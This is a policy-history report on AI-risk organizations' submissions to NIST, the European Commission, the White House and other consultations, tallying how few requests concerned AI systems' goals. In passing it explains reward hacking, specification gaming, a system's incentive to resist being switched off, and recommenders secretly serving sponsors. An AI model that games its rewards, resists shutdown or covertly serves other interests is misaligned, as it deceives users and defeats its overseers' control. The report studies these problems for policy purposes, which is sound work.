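The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) began by arguing that companies help develop standards when they expect something in return, such as more customers, a better reputation or some protection from lawsuits. These rewards come mostly from standards that matter when people buy and sell things. A standard for safe research, long before there is a product, offers companies much less. NIST would therefore underestimate the need for safety standards if it judged that need by what companies were asking for.

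The signatories did not quantify the shortfall. They relied on Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) for the claim that basic research needs standards that the market does not reflect. Cihon was one of their contacts for the letter. CHAI recommended the same report to NIST.

Their proposal still left industry in the lead. They called current federal policy on standards adequate, and wanted the government to fill the gaps by funding research and announcing that future contracts would require compliance with standards, which would create some of the missing demand.

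They then proposed five standards:

| Proposal | What it would involve | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially robust training certificates | Evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Other property |
| Standardized explainability levels | A scale for how completely, how easily and to whom developers can explain a system | Other property |
| Explainability with domain-specific language | Explanations in the vocabulary of a field such as finance or medicine | Other property |
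| Safety development process standard | A safety checklist for researchers, or best practices for each level of risk | Related property |
| Machine-readable declarations | Statements in a fixed format about conflicts of interest, side effects and compliance with safety standards | Related property |

The safety process standard comes closest to addressing a system's goals. Before implementing a system, researchers would record a precise specification, the steps taken to make it robust, and their methods of assurance. Someone could compare that specification with what people want, but the proposal does not include this step. A researcher could therefore fill in the checklist perfectly for a system specified to do the wrong thing.

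The declaration of side effects has a similar limit. Designers would state which kinds of side effects they had considered and how they had set up the system's incentives to reduce them. The signatories were concerned with side effects that occur "relative to their intended goals", so designers would take the goal as given and address only the side effects of pursuing it.

As an example of a conflict of interest, they wrote that a mapping service should declare whether sponsorship influences the routes it recommends. A service influenced in this way serves the sponsor's goal at the expense of the driver's, which is arguably a small alignment problem. The declaration would inform the driver, but the service could keep recommending the same routes.

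The summary near the start of the letter mistakenly lists explainability with domain-specific language twice, as items three and four, and omits the safety process standard. An official who read only the summary would have missed this standard, the one proposal that asks researchers to write down what their system is for. The full proposal appears three pages later.

Besides the five standards, the letter lists five process recommendations for the government. The most ambitious was a National Testbed for AI within NIST, which would share data and computing power with outside researchers. The others were to support American companies and academics in standards bodies, use standards in procurement, explain the legal and economic effects of each standard in plain language, and help small businesses comply.

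The signatories made five more requests elsewhere in the letter. They wanted the government to take part in international standards bodies, prioritize research that standards depend on, and develop standards for accountability and bias in its own use of AI. They also recommended the OECD principles and an assessment list from the European Commission's expert group as guides. One question they quoted from the European list was who the "human in control" is. This concerns oversight, so the recommendation counts as a related property.

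Finally, the signatories asked NIST to keep favoring performance standards, which specify a result, over prescriptive standards, which specify a design. They wanted to avoid holding back innovation. This preference would have made assistance games harder to standardize, because requiring a machine to be uncertain about its objective prescribes its design. A performance standard could instead test whether a system lets its operators stop it in the middle of a task. None of the three letters proposes such a test.

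### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2019) began by asking for a standard for forecasts. It argued that officials rely on predictions about AI but have no good way to tell which forecasters to believe. A well-formed prediction should be unambiguous, have a deadline and come with a probability. OpenAI's example was a 5 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before 1 January 2020. NIST could also set a standard for a forecaster's track record, using a scoring rule that compares past probabilities with what happened.

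OpenAI's definition of AI safety includes assurance that powerful systems will act on "the (human) values imparted to them by their developers or operators". This differs from an assistance game, in which the machine serves the person it is helping. OpenAI's wording does not cover a system's users, who may want something other than what its developer or operator wants.

OpenAI discussed objectives in two other passages but did not ask NIST to do anything about them. In one, it referred NIST to a collection of examples of "specification gaming", in which systems satisfy the literal objective but miss its purpose. In the other, it said that some safety techniques cannot wait until a product is finished, because developers might need to train systems with "additional objectives" that encourage safe behavior.

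OpenAI did offer some of its unpublished research as a possible basis for a standard. It was building hazardous virtual worlds in which a simulated agent has to complete a task without causing harm. If researchers agreed on a set of these worlds, a company could use them to test an agent before putting it to work in a factory. This tests for side effects, so it counts as a related property. OpenAI presented the idea as a future possibility, so counting it as a request is generous. OpenAI also suggested that NIST might support a standard measure of the output of generative models, such as the quality of synthetic images.

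OpenAI was more specific about what NIST could do right away. It asked for workshops bringing together industry, academia and government, and for an "AI Safety Testbed" with a computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a set of safety tests open to everyone. It said the testbed would probably need more federal funding for safety research. It also wanted the United States to lead on international standards, so that regulators would be ready when companies began deploying large, general-purpose systems around the world.

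There are seven requests in all, five of them about process. OpenAI mostly wanted better ways to measure AI systems and better places to do it. Unlike CHAI, it did not ask the government to require anything of companies.

### How much of it concerned goals

| Code | CHAI | Joint letter | OpenAI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Related property | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 18.8% |
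| Other property | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 15.6% |
| Process | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 62.5% |
| All requests | 10 | 15 | 7 | 32 | 100% |

Only one of the 32 requests, CHAI's audit, concerned goals, and it was a borderline case. A stricter reader could classify the audit as process and count zero. A more generous reader could add two proposals from the joint letter, arguing that a specification is a statement of goals and that a hidden sponsor is a competing goal. That would give 3 of 32, or 9.4 percent. The total of 32 is less certain than the count of requests about goals, since another reader might split or merge some of the requests about process.

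The count understates how much CHAI said about goals. Five of the six paragraphs in its first answer explain what is wrong with fixed objectives and what might replace them. In that answer, the Berkeley research center explained the alignment problem and made clear that it considered the problem fundamental, but it did not say what a standard on alignment should contain.

NIST's choice of questions probably contributed to this. Ten of the 18 were about American leadership or the role of the federal government, so respondents who went through them in order would naturally write about funding, purchasing and international bodies. These were also the subjects the three letters agreed on. All three asked for American involvement in international standards and federal money for safety research, and both OpenAI and the joint group wanted a testbed at NIST.

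## The European Commission's 2020 White Paper: who answered and what they asked for

While NIST had asked about standards, the European Commission asked the public in February 2020 about a possible law. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed that some AI systems would have to meet legal requirements and pass a check before anyone could sell them in the European Union. Respondents could argue about which systems the law should cover, who should check them and who should pay when one did harm.

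### The test for "high-risk" AI

The requirements would apply only to "high-risk" applications, which would normally have to meet two criteria. First, the application would have to belong to a sector where "significant risks can be expected to occur". The law would list these sectors in full, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. Second, the particular use would have to be one where "significant risks are likely to arise". Officials could judge this by the use's effects on people, including injury, death, major damage and legal consequences.

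The White Paper proposed treating two kinds of AI as high-risk in every sector: systems that affect hiring or workers' rights, and systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognizing faces in a public square. It did not cover military AI.

The Commission illustrated the second criterion with hospital appointment scheduling. Healthcare might well be a high-risk sector, it reasoned, but a flaw in a scheduling system would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. On that reasoning, the requirements would probably not cover a system whose confusing letters caused patients to lose their place on the waiting list.

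High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Before sale, they would also need a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements. Sellers of other systems could apply for a voluntary quality label.

The White Paper mentions the goals of AI systems twice, though alignment is not on its list of requirements. In its discussion of how to define AI, the European Commission wrote, "Humans determine and programme the goals, which an AI system should optimise for." This is the "standard model" that CHAI had criticized in its letter to NIST eight months earlier. A more promising footnote on record-keeping suggests that developers could have to document "what the model shall optimise for". An inspector with that document could at least ask whether the objective was sensible,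 though the White Paper does not direct inspectors to do so.

### Who answered

The consultation opened on 19 February. Respondents originally had until 19 May, but the Commission extended the deadline to 14 June, as the Dublin think tank IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020) noted. The online survey drew 1,215 responses. Scalzo (2021), in *A European strategy on AI*, a Commission official's presentation, sorted them by type:

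| Respondents | Survey responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33.4% |
| Business and industry | 352 | 29.0% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13.2% |
| Academia | 152 | 12.5% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6.0% |
| Other | 72 | 5.9% |

The total rises to more than 1,250 when it includes position papers sent without a survey response, according to *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from the electronics industry association AENEAS. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues analyzed 408 position papers for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Most of these must have accompanied a survey response, because the papers sent alone account only for the difference between the number of survey responses and the higher total.

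At least three submissions came from AI-risk circles. GovAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in their own names, FLI in *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”*. The third, *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), came from six researchers with positions in Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen. They described themselves as a group of academics and named the Leverhulme Centre among their employers. CSER posted the text on its website as the work of "our researchers". The third submission could be left out because no AI-risk organization signed it, but counting it seems fairer, since CSER publicly adopted it.

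OpenAI also responded. Renda and colleagues quote its request for a multinational governance body with a permanent secretariat that could measure AI systems and make "spot checks". At least four AI-risk organizations, broadly defined, therefore responded to the White Paper.

| Total used | AI-risk submissions (3) | With OpenAI (4) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,250 contributions of all kinds | 0.24% | 0.32% |
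| 1,215 survey responses | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 809 survey responses, without citizens | 0.37% | 0.49% |
| 408 position papers | 0.74% | 0.98% |

The last row is arguably the fairest comparison, because writing a position paper takes much more work than ticking boxes. All of these figures are lower bounds, since it is unclear whether CHAI, MIRI, the Partnership on AI or CSET answered. American organizations could respond, as Science|Business (2020) listed the United States among the countries that contributions came from. If all four answered, the broad count would be 8 of 1,215, or about 0.7 percent. A participation rate can't be calculated for these four, and recording them as absent would be a mistake.

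AI-risk organizations sent three submissions, one more than they sent to NIST's first call, but their share of the total was far below their 2.1 percent share of the NIST responses. Matching that percentage would have taken about 25 submissions, and there were probably fewer AI-risk organizations than that.

The survey asked respondents to rate six concerns: safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, explainability, compensation and accuracy. None explicitly covered alignment, so people who only ticked boxes could not report the concern that a system might pursue the wrong goal, unless they counted it under "safety". Belfield and colleagues rated all six "very important" and asked the Commission to add a seventh, security against attacks.

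Renda and colleagues extracted up to three central arguments from each position paper, then looked separately for its views on four fixed topics: the definition of AI, costs, institutions and the requirements. The three AI-risk submissions contain 54 recommendations in total, so at most nine could appear among the central arguments. The study team also wrote a brief summary of every paper, but an official who relied on the main tables would have missed most of the detail in a long one.

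### Which systems the law should cover

GovAI objected to the words "expected" and "likely" in the two-part test. Catastrophes are usually unlikely, so a test that requires significant risks to be likely could miss the worst ones. GovAI proposed defining risk by both the likelihood of a harmful event and its severity, as the Commission's product-safety guidance already did. Its example was AI in a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but would do enormous harm.

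Suppose one AI system controls a reactor's cooling and another steers a robot that delivers meals in a hospital.

| System | Chance of an accident in a year | Damage if it happens | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling | 1 in 100,000 | €100 billion | €1,000,000 |
| Meal robot | 9 in 10 | €50,000 | €45,000 |

Only the robot is likely to have an accident, but the reactor system's expected damage is about 22 times the robot's. If 100 reactors used the system for 30 years, the chance of at least one accident would be about 3 percent.

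Multiplying likelihood by severity also has a weakness, because it depends on an estimate of the likelihood. The two systems in the table would have the same expected damage if the chance of a reactor accident were 1 in 2.2 million instead of 1 in 100,000. For a new kind of software, engineers may have no good way to tell which figure is closer. GovAI acknowledged that such estimates are difficult but pointed out that regulators already make them for other products.

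The Commission would probably have classed the use of AI in a nuclear reactor as high-risk. The White Paper named energy as a likely high-risk sector and counted a risk of death among the relevant effects. Belfield and colleagues listed nuclear plant operations as a high-risk use and praised the Commission's test for already considering both severity and likelihood. Two groups of specialists who supported the proposal had read the same sentences differently, which was a good reason to rewrite them.

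GovAI warned that the test's sector list also made it unclear how to classify AI systems used in many sectors. A cybersecurity tool, for example, can protect a bank, a hospital or a power grid, and a personal assistant can help with almost anything. GovAI said such systems might escape scrutiny despite posing more risk than a system confined to one sector. It expected the problem to grow because AI was becoming more general, and cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as one sign of this.

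Belfield and colleagues raised the same issue, focusing on suppliers. Companies increasingly build products around multi-purpose components bought from others. If a firm sells a medical adviser that runs on another company's language model, the law could make the firm solely responsible and require the supplier only to avoid contract terms that hinder the firm. The Cambridge group thought this "clearly insufficient", because the component might be the part that needs testing, and wanted the requirements to apply to suppliers as well.

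Both groups also wanted risk assessments to consider how widely a system is used. The White Paper proposed to judge "the level of risk of a given use", but a small risk per use adds up. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone each time it runs would harm about one person a day if used a million times a day, but about one person every 64 years if used 300 times a week. GovAI added that counting users would spare many small companies, whose products reach few people.

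All three submissions asked the Commission to consider harm to society as well as to individuals. A recommendation algorithm might shift each user's opinions too little for anyone to measure, yet change the result of an election when it reaches millions. Such effects are hard to prove, and GovAI urged caution. It noted that closer inspection had not supported the many news reports that YouTube's algorithm steered viewers towards radical videos.

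Finally, FLI and the Cambridge group wanted more than two levels of risk. They pointed to a German government commission's five-level scheme, which ranged from no special rules to a ban. FLI said that an all-or-nothing system gives companies a strong incentive to keep the high-risk category small and then argue that their products fall outside it. It also thought the top level might be needed one day for systems that lack human control and "predictable AI alignment with goals". More levels were a popular idea, and Renda and colleagues found at least six position papers that recommended the German scheme.

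### Checks before and after sale

The Cambridge group mainly asked the Commission to keep its plan for independent testing before sale and "not water it down". Belfield and colleagues argued that companies should not assess themselves because small firms would have to build an assessment system that large ones could easily afford, developers often know little about their products' risks, and self-assessment had failed before, at companies including Volkswagen and Boeing. They also opposed exempting systems already on the market.

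GovAI agreed that self-assessment would be neither sufficient nor fair for high-risk systems, although a footnote allowed that it might be appropriate for some levels of a finer risk scale. It also quoted a RAND report that described the methods for testing AI as "nowhere close" to ensuring safety. GovAI wrote that engineers could not yet prove mathematically that a machine learning system meets its specification, as they can for some traditional software. It therefore asked the Commission to fund research on testing and on interpretability, which means working out how a system reaches its outputs. The need for this research complicates independent assessment, because a laboratory without reliable tests can issue a certificate that means little but may still increase customers' trust in the product. GovAI's answer was that the test centers could do some of the research.

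FLI was more concerned with what happens after a system passes. Some products keep learning in use, so the version that an assessor approved may differ from the one that a customer has a year later. The Future of Life Institute distinguished two cases:

- In a *centralized* system, every copy shares one model. A company's voice assistants might all send what they learn to the same server, where the company can inspect the result.
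- In a *decentralized* system, each copy learns separately. An office-cleaning robot that is offline for privacy reasons adapts to its own building, and after a few months no two robots behave alike.

FLI asked that producers resubmit such systems at intervals set by the officials who assessed them. This is simple enough for the voice assistant, but the robots have no single model to resubmit. For them, FLI suggested that the sales contract could require anonymous audits of a random sample. It admitted that this needed more research, and that products of either kind were still uncommon.

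Liability raised a related problem. Suppose the cleaning robot learns to wedge fire doors open because that makes its rounds quicker, and someone dies in a fire. Under European law, the producer might have two defenses. The "development risk" defense applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale. The "later defect" defense applies if the defect did not exist when the customer received the product. Both seem to apply if the robot learned this behavior in the customer's office.

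FLI wanted to restrict both defenses. It argued that producers already know learning systems can develop in unexpected ways, so they can foresee that unexpected behavior may occur. It also argued that because learning makes the product valuable, the results of that learning are not a separate, later fault. FLI would still have excused producers in some cases, such as when a customer cut the system off from safety updates or deliberately fed it misleading examples.

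One objection is that a producer who expects surprises in general may still have no way to predict a particular one, such as the fire doors. In practice, FLI's rule would make producers pay for almost anything their products learned. FLI did not put it so bluntly, but it argued that a software update costs much less than a traditional recall, so producers could afford to fix problems as they found them. It also wanted to require producers to look for problems. German law already required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and European drug companies already reported suspected side effects to a shared system.

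To help with this monitoring, Belfield and colleagues asked developers to record how much computing power they used to build and test a system. An auditor could compare that figure with the computing power the company owned. If a company had 1,000 processors and could account for the work of only 200, the auditor would know to ask about the other 800.

They also asked for records of incidents, including bugs, unexpected behavior and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. GovAI proposed a shared database of incidents, perhaps an international one like the International Atomic Energy Agency's for nuclear plants. Because companies might hesitate to report their own failures, GovAI suggested protecting their anonymity or paying for reports.

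Both groups used stock trading to explain a danger that testing one product at a time would miss. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Prices recovered, partly because the exchanges had circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash. GovAI warned that a similar failure in defense or cybersecurity might be irreversible. It wanted assessors to test such systems in conditions similar to those in which the systems would be used.

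The Cambridge group also doubted that putting a human in charge would always help, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it. Belfield and colleagues suggested making operators review a random selection of outputs to keep them alert. They warned that without measures like this, the human might be there mainly to take the blame.

### AI loyalty and conflicts of interest

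FLI and GovAI both asked for disclosure of conflicts of interest. FLI's example, which also appeared in the joint letter to NIST, was a mapping service that quietly favors certain businesses. GovAI's was a virtual assistant that promotes its maker's products when better ones are available. GovAI wrote that users may expect an algorithm to be "aligned with their best interests", while developers have reasons to align it with their own commercial interests. Users can rarely detect this "misalignment", so GovAI wanted developers to disclose how the product makes money and to label sponsored results.

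FLI went further and asked assessors to consider "loyalty". Both organizations cited a 2020 paper on the idea by Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner. A loyal system minimizes conflicts of interest, discloses any that remain, and is designed "to act in ways that prioritize the interests of users". FLI's example of disloyalty was a tutoring system that appears to choose the most useful reading for a student but actually chooses articles that promote its sponsors' views on nicotine or taxes. FLI wrote that such a system maximizes "utility functions unknown to the user". A utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes, so FLI was asking assessors to check which outcomes a system pursues.

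Loyalty and alignment overlap, but they are not the same. Three invented cases involving a mapping service show where they differ:

| What the service does | Why | Would disclosure reveal it? | Could a loyalty check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds four minutes to pass a restaurant | The restaurant pays the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Saves four minutes by using an icy mountain road | The developer told it to minimize driving time and forgot about ice | No | Perhaps |
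| Saves four minutes by sending traffic past a school | The driver wants to arrive sooner | No | No |

In the first case, the system does what its developer wants but not what the driver wants, so whether it counts as an alignment failure depends on whose wishes matter. The second case is the kind of problem CHAI described to NIST. Nobody wanted drivers on the icy road, but the objective left something out. Disclosure cannot help here because the developer has nothing to disclose. FLI assumed that producers "will undoubtedly be aware" of their conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for a sponsorship deal but not for a mistake in an objective.

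A loyalty check could identify the icy-road case if assessors studied how the service behaved, but not if they only asked how the company earned its money. Neither measure would help in the third case, because the service is loyal to the driver and the harm falls on other people.

In the section of its submission on harm to society, FLI warned that a system can do damage precisely because it pursues its goals so effectively. It quoted draft guidance from January 2020 in which the White House budget office wrote that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". At least one official draft had already described the alignment problem. FLI concluded that the Commission must "monitor for" harm from systems that achieve their goals too well, such as those that maximize clicks. CHAI had given NIST the same example.

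FLI and the Cambridge group both made a third proposal related to loyalty, that a company using an AI system in place of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser should owe the customer the same duties the professional did. A company that gives financial advice through software, for example, would have to act in the client's interest. The two submissions use almost identical wording, and both describe a system that performs "a portion of" a professional's function or replaces it "entirely". Either one group borrowed from the other or both worked from a shared draft, so the three submissions may represent fewer than three independent opinions.

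### How much of it concerned goals

The scheme used for the NIST letters needs one more code here, "legal design", because a law raises questions that a standards plan does not. This code covers requests about which systems the law applies to, who is liable and how officials enforce it, and it ranks just above process. Each recommendation listed in a submission counts as one request, including seven in which the Cambridge group asked the Commission to keep something it had already proposed.

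| Code | GovAI | FLI | Cambridge group | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7.4% |
| Related property | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11.1% |
| Other property | 1 | 0 | 13 | 14 | 25.9% |
| Legal design | 4 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 38.9% |
| Process | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 16.7% |
| All requests | 16 | 10 | 28 | 54 | 100% |

The four requests about goals are the two on conflicts of interest, FLI's request for a loyalty assessment, and FLI's recommendation on harm to society, which includes the passage about systems that achieve their goals too well. The corresponding recommendations from GovAI and the Cambridge group mention only the harm, so they count as requests about related properties.

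The conflict-of-interest requests are the hardest to classify. In the joint letter to NIST, conflicts of interest were part of a broader declaration that counted as a related property. Here they are separate requests, and GovAI explains its own by comparing what an algorithm pursues with what its user wants. Classifying them as a related property again would leave two requests about goals (3.7 percent), or one (1.9 percent) if only the loyalty assessment is accepted.

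A more generous count could add two more. The Cambridge group's incident records would include reward hacking, a failure of goals, but only as one of five listed examples. FLI mentions alignment as a reason for a possible ban in its request for more levels of risk. Counting both would bring the total to 6 of 54, or 11.1 percent.

On the main count, requests about goals make up a larger share than the 3.1 percent in the NIST letters, though with so few requests, one coding decision can change the result considerably. These requests also differed from the audit that CHAI had proposed. FLI and GovAI mostly worried about companies building systems that serve someone other than the user, a problem that consumer-protection officials would recognize without knowing alignment research.

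None of the three submissions addressed the White Paper's footnote about documenting what a model optimizes for. An assessor conducting FLI's loyalty assessment could have used that documentation to compare the system's objective with what users assumed it was doing. The Cambridge group came closest, adding "objective function" in brackets when it quoted the record-keeping requirement, but its recommendations on record-keeping concerned data, computing power, incidents and audit trails.

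## Other calls for comment, and the OECD's expert group

In 2016, almost four years before the White Paper, several of the same organizations answered a White House call for comment. Most of them wrote more bluntly about the goals of AI systems than they did in response to the White Paper. The 2016 call came before the first general frameworks, so it serves as a baseline for later calls.

### The White House request of 2016

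In June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comments on AI. Its list of topics, which MIRI quoted at the top of its response, included "the safety and control issues for AI". The closest topic in NIST's 2019 call was the question about trustworthy properties.

Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House officials, reported 161 responses. At least four (2.5 percent) came from AI-risk organizations, with two from MIRI researchers who wrote separately and one each from FHI and FLI. The broad count also includes OpenAI's response, for a total of five (3.1 percent). Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder of CSER, also responded, but gave only the University of Cambridge as an affiliation. Counting Price's response would bring the total to six (3.7 percent).

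These figures are minimums, since they rest on MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a blog post with extracts from 14 responses. The total is also generous. The full set, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes three entries from one person, a response whose entire advice was "Use Clarke's three laws!" (presumably meaning Asimov's), and the same text submitted twice by another respondent.

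For FHI, Nick Bostrom recommended research on four problems. The hospital system that shortens its waiting list can illustrate them:

- *Scalable oversight* means keeping a system on course when people can seldom give it feedback. A clerk who has time to read 20 of the system's 2,000 letters needs some way to influence the other 1,980.
- *Interruptibility* means removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped. If the system earns a reward for every name it takes off the list, being switched off costs it all the rewards it would have earned later.
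- *Reward hacking* would include causing problems so as to collect a reward for solving them, which was FHI's own example.
- *Value learning* means working out what people want without asking them, even though they do not always act rationally. A patient who has missed three appointments may still want the operation.

Anthony Aguirre of FLI wrote that "values alignment of AI is not automatic", because people stating a goal leave out whatever they take for granted. FLI wanted more funding for 18 research topics, including interpretability, "values modeling" and corrigibility, the property of accepting correction.

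MIRI's Andrew Critch was more concerned with how researchers are trained. Machine learning had advanced quickly because people built things and watched what happened, but Critch thought this was a bad way to approach the last stages of developing a superintelligent machine. Critch wanted researchers to learn the habit, common in computer security, of trying to break their own systems. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explained that the worry was about systems that "may pursue their programmed goals all too well", not about machines rebelling. Soares recommended technical research and incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing, and advised against broad regulation.

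Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding to help build systems "aligned with their users' values". In its 2019 letter to NIST, OpenAI referred instead to the values of developers or operators. The difference may be due more to a change of drafter than to a change of policy.

Most of these were requests for research money, which count as process in the scheme used for the NIST letters. But FHI named the problems it wanted funded, so counting its requests as process would hide how directly it raised the subject of goals.

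Organizations outside the AI-risk field also raised the subject. The AI company GoodAI mentioned "value alignment", and X, Google's former research laboratory, endorsed work on reward hacking. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) said most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but it still wanted systems to work according to values aligned with those of users and society. At least eight of the 161 responses (5 percent) dealt with systems' goals, including three from outside both the strict and broad groups.

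Others thought the worry was misplaced. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, an assumption Soares had said researchers did not make. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

In its report that October, the White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. But it recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities, and discussed the open problems, including reward hacking, set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Google researchers and others. MIRI called the result "very promising". It had got much of what it wanted, since Soares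 had asked for research and opposed broad regulation.

### The House of Lords, 2017

By then, British AI-risk groups were also writing to Parliament. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, had submitted joint written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). A year later, the House of Lords set up its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In its *Call for evidence* (2017), the committee said it wanted to hear from "as many people and organisations as possible", by 6 September and in no more than six pages.

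*UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017), in the trade publication AI Business, put the published evidence at 200 items on 11 October. At least two of these, or about 1 percent, came from AI-risk organizations (CSER and FHI). Counting the Leverhulme Centre would make it three (1.5 percent). It is unclear whether the American organizations responded.

*Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), CSER's submission, had three parts. In the first, Beard argued that the committee should care about who gets the benefits of AI as well as how large they are. The second was about the catastrophic risks that future AI could pose, and the third was about how government intervention might reduce or worsen those risks. Beard tied each part to one of the committee's questions, and placed catastrophic risk under the one about the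 ethical implications of AI. A respondent who wanted to raise a subject could usually find a question to put it under, which makes NIST's 2019 questions a weaker excuse for leaving a subject out.

The Cambridge submissions again shared some contributors. A Leverhulme researcher contributed to CSER's submission. Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's executive director, wrote most of the Centre's submission, and CSER noted that its own staff had contributed to it.

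The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, described FHI's written evidence as "explicit about long-term AI safety concerns" in *Artificial Intelligence?*, its commentary on the inquiry. FHI also offered to help with policy thinking on the subject, and the think tank urged the Lords to accept.

### The US research plan, 2018

In 2016 the AI-risk organizations mostly asked for research funding. NITRD's *Request for Information* (2018), published on 26 September, invited comments on the document that sets priorities for US federal AI research. The comment period ended a month later.

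None of the AI-risk organizations answered. NITRD posted the responses it received under 46 entries, and none is from FHI, GovAI, FLI, CSER, MIRI, CHAI or the Leverhulme Centre, all of which existed by then. OpenAI, whose response came from Jack Clark, is the only member of the broad count among the entries (1 of 46, or 2.2 percent). The Partnership on AI could have answered but did not, and CSET did not yet exist.

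The respondents included IBM (twice), Microsoft, Nvidia, the digital-rights group EPIC and several medical associations. Some had taken part in the 2016 debate. AAAI wrote again, once alone and once with three other scientific societies. So did Ryan Hagemann, the sceptic who had written the Niskanen Center's remark about debate clubs. The organizations he had been arguing with did not respond.

This is the clearest case of non-participation in the period, and it concerned the subject on which these organizations had the most specific requests. FHI could have resubmitted its four problems with very little editing. AI-risk researchers may have influenced the plan through workshops or personal contacts, but their organizations submitted no comment.

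### Export controls, 2018–2020

The next American call, in November 2018, concerned export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked for help in deciding which new technologies to restrict. After requests for more time, the bureau moved the deadline to 10 January 2019 in a Federal Register notice.

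Nearly 250 companies, associations, advocacy groups and universities commented, according to the law firm Debevoise's *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (2019). AI was one of 14 broad categories in the notice. Many of the main commenters argued that AI was already so widely used commercially that it was hardly "emerging", and that controls would hurt American firms without protecting national security. They wanted any controls to target particular uses or users and to involve allied countries.

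CSER's report on its activities lists advice to the bureau, so at least one AI-risk organization answered. That is 0.4 percent of 250, or 0.8 percent on the broad count, which includes CSET. GovAI named export controls among its research topics for 2019, but it is unclear whether it sent the bureau anything.

CSET's letter, by its director, Jason Matheny, arrived on the last day. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) considered three things the government could control: AI software, the chips that run it, and the machines that make the chips.

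Matheny argued that software was the worst target for controls because it is easy to copy and hard to define legally. Under a vague rule, conscientious researchers would share too little, while "the brazen" would exploit the ambiguity. Controls might also drive away foreign researchers and damage the government's already fragile relationship with AI companies. He made an exception for products that help authoritarian governments with censorship or mass surveillance.

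Controls on chips risked encouraging other countries to make their own. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own chips instead, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while its Chinese competitors gained the money and the experience.

That left chip-making equipment. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced about 94 percent of it, so a few friendly governments could control nearly the whole supply. One set of the latest lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, cost $120 million, and the equipment for a whole factory typically cost more than $10 billion. Matheny cited a rule of thumb that these costs double about every four years. At that rate, a newcomer who took eight years to catch up would pay $40 billion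 instead of $10 billion.

Controls on equipment could also encourage China to build its own equipment. Matheny responded that existing controls had not had this effect because the machines were too difficult to make. But stricter controls would give China a stronger reason to try, and the letter gives no estimate of how long it would take to succeed.

The letter requests nothing about the goals of AI systems, but it would be unfair to fault CSET for this. The bureau asked which technologies to keep from rival states, and a system with the wrong goal is a problem whoever owns it. When NIST asked a more relevant question five months later, CSET mentioned misspecified goals.

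OpenAI responded to the bureau's next call for comments, which closed in November 2020, through a joint submission with Microsoft. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before. The companies proposed building protections into the technology itself to block uses that harm national security while preserving beneficial ones (Microsoft, 2020). Like safety research, this approach depends on controlling what a system does after it leaves the developer. It would also let the companies keep selling abroad.

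### Ethics guidelines and regulation, 2018–2020

CSER's activities report also lists advice to two international bodies that winter, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. CSER's comment on the expert group's draft ethics guidelines was one of more than 500 the Commission received. It is unclear how many people answered the UN panel's call, or whether any other AI-risk organization did.

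The White House budget office, OMB (2020), invited anyone to submit comments through the government's regulations website by 13 March on its draft guidance for regulating AI. In its comment, EPIC (2020) asked OMB to extend the guidance to the government's own use of AI and to prohibit secret profiling.

FLI quoted OMB's draft guidance to the European Commission, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, cited it in a letter to Congress supporting H.R. 6216. Tegmark argued that agencies could follow the guidance only if they had good methods of assessing risk, which the bill would have NIST develop. Neither document was a reply to OMB, and it is unclear whether FLI sent one.

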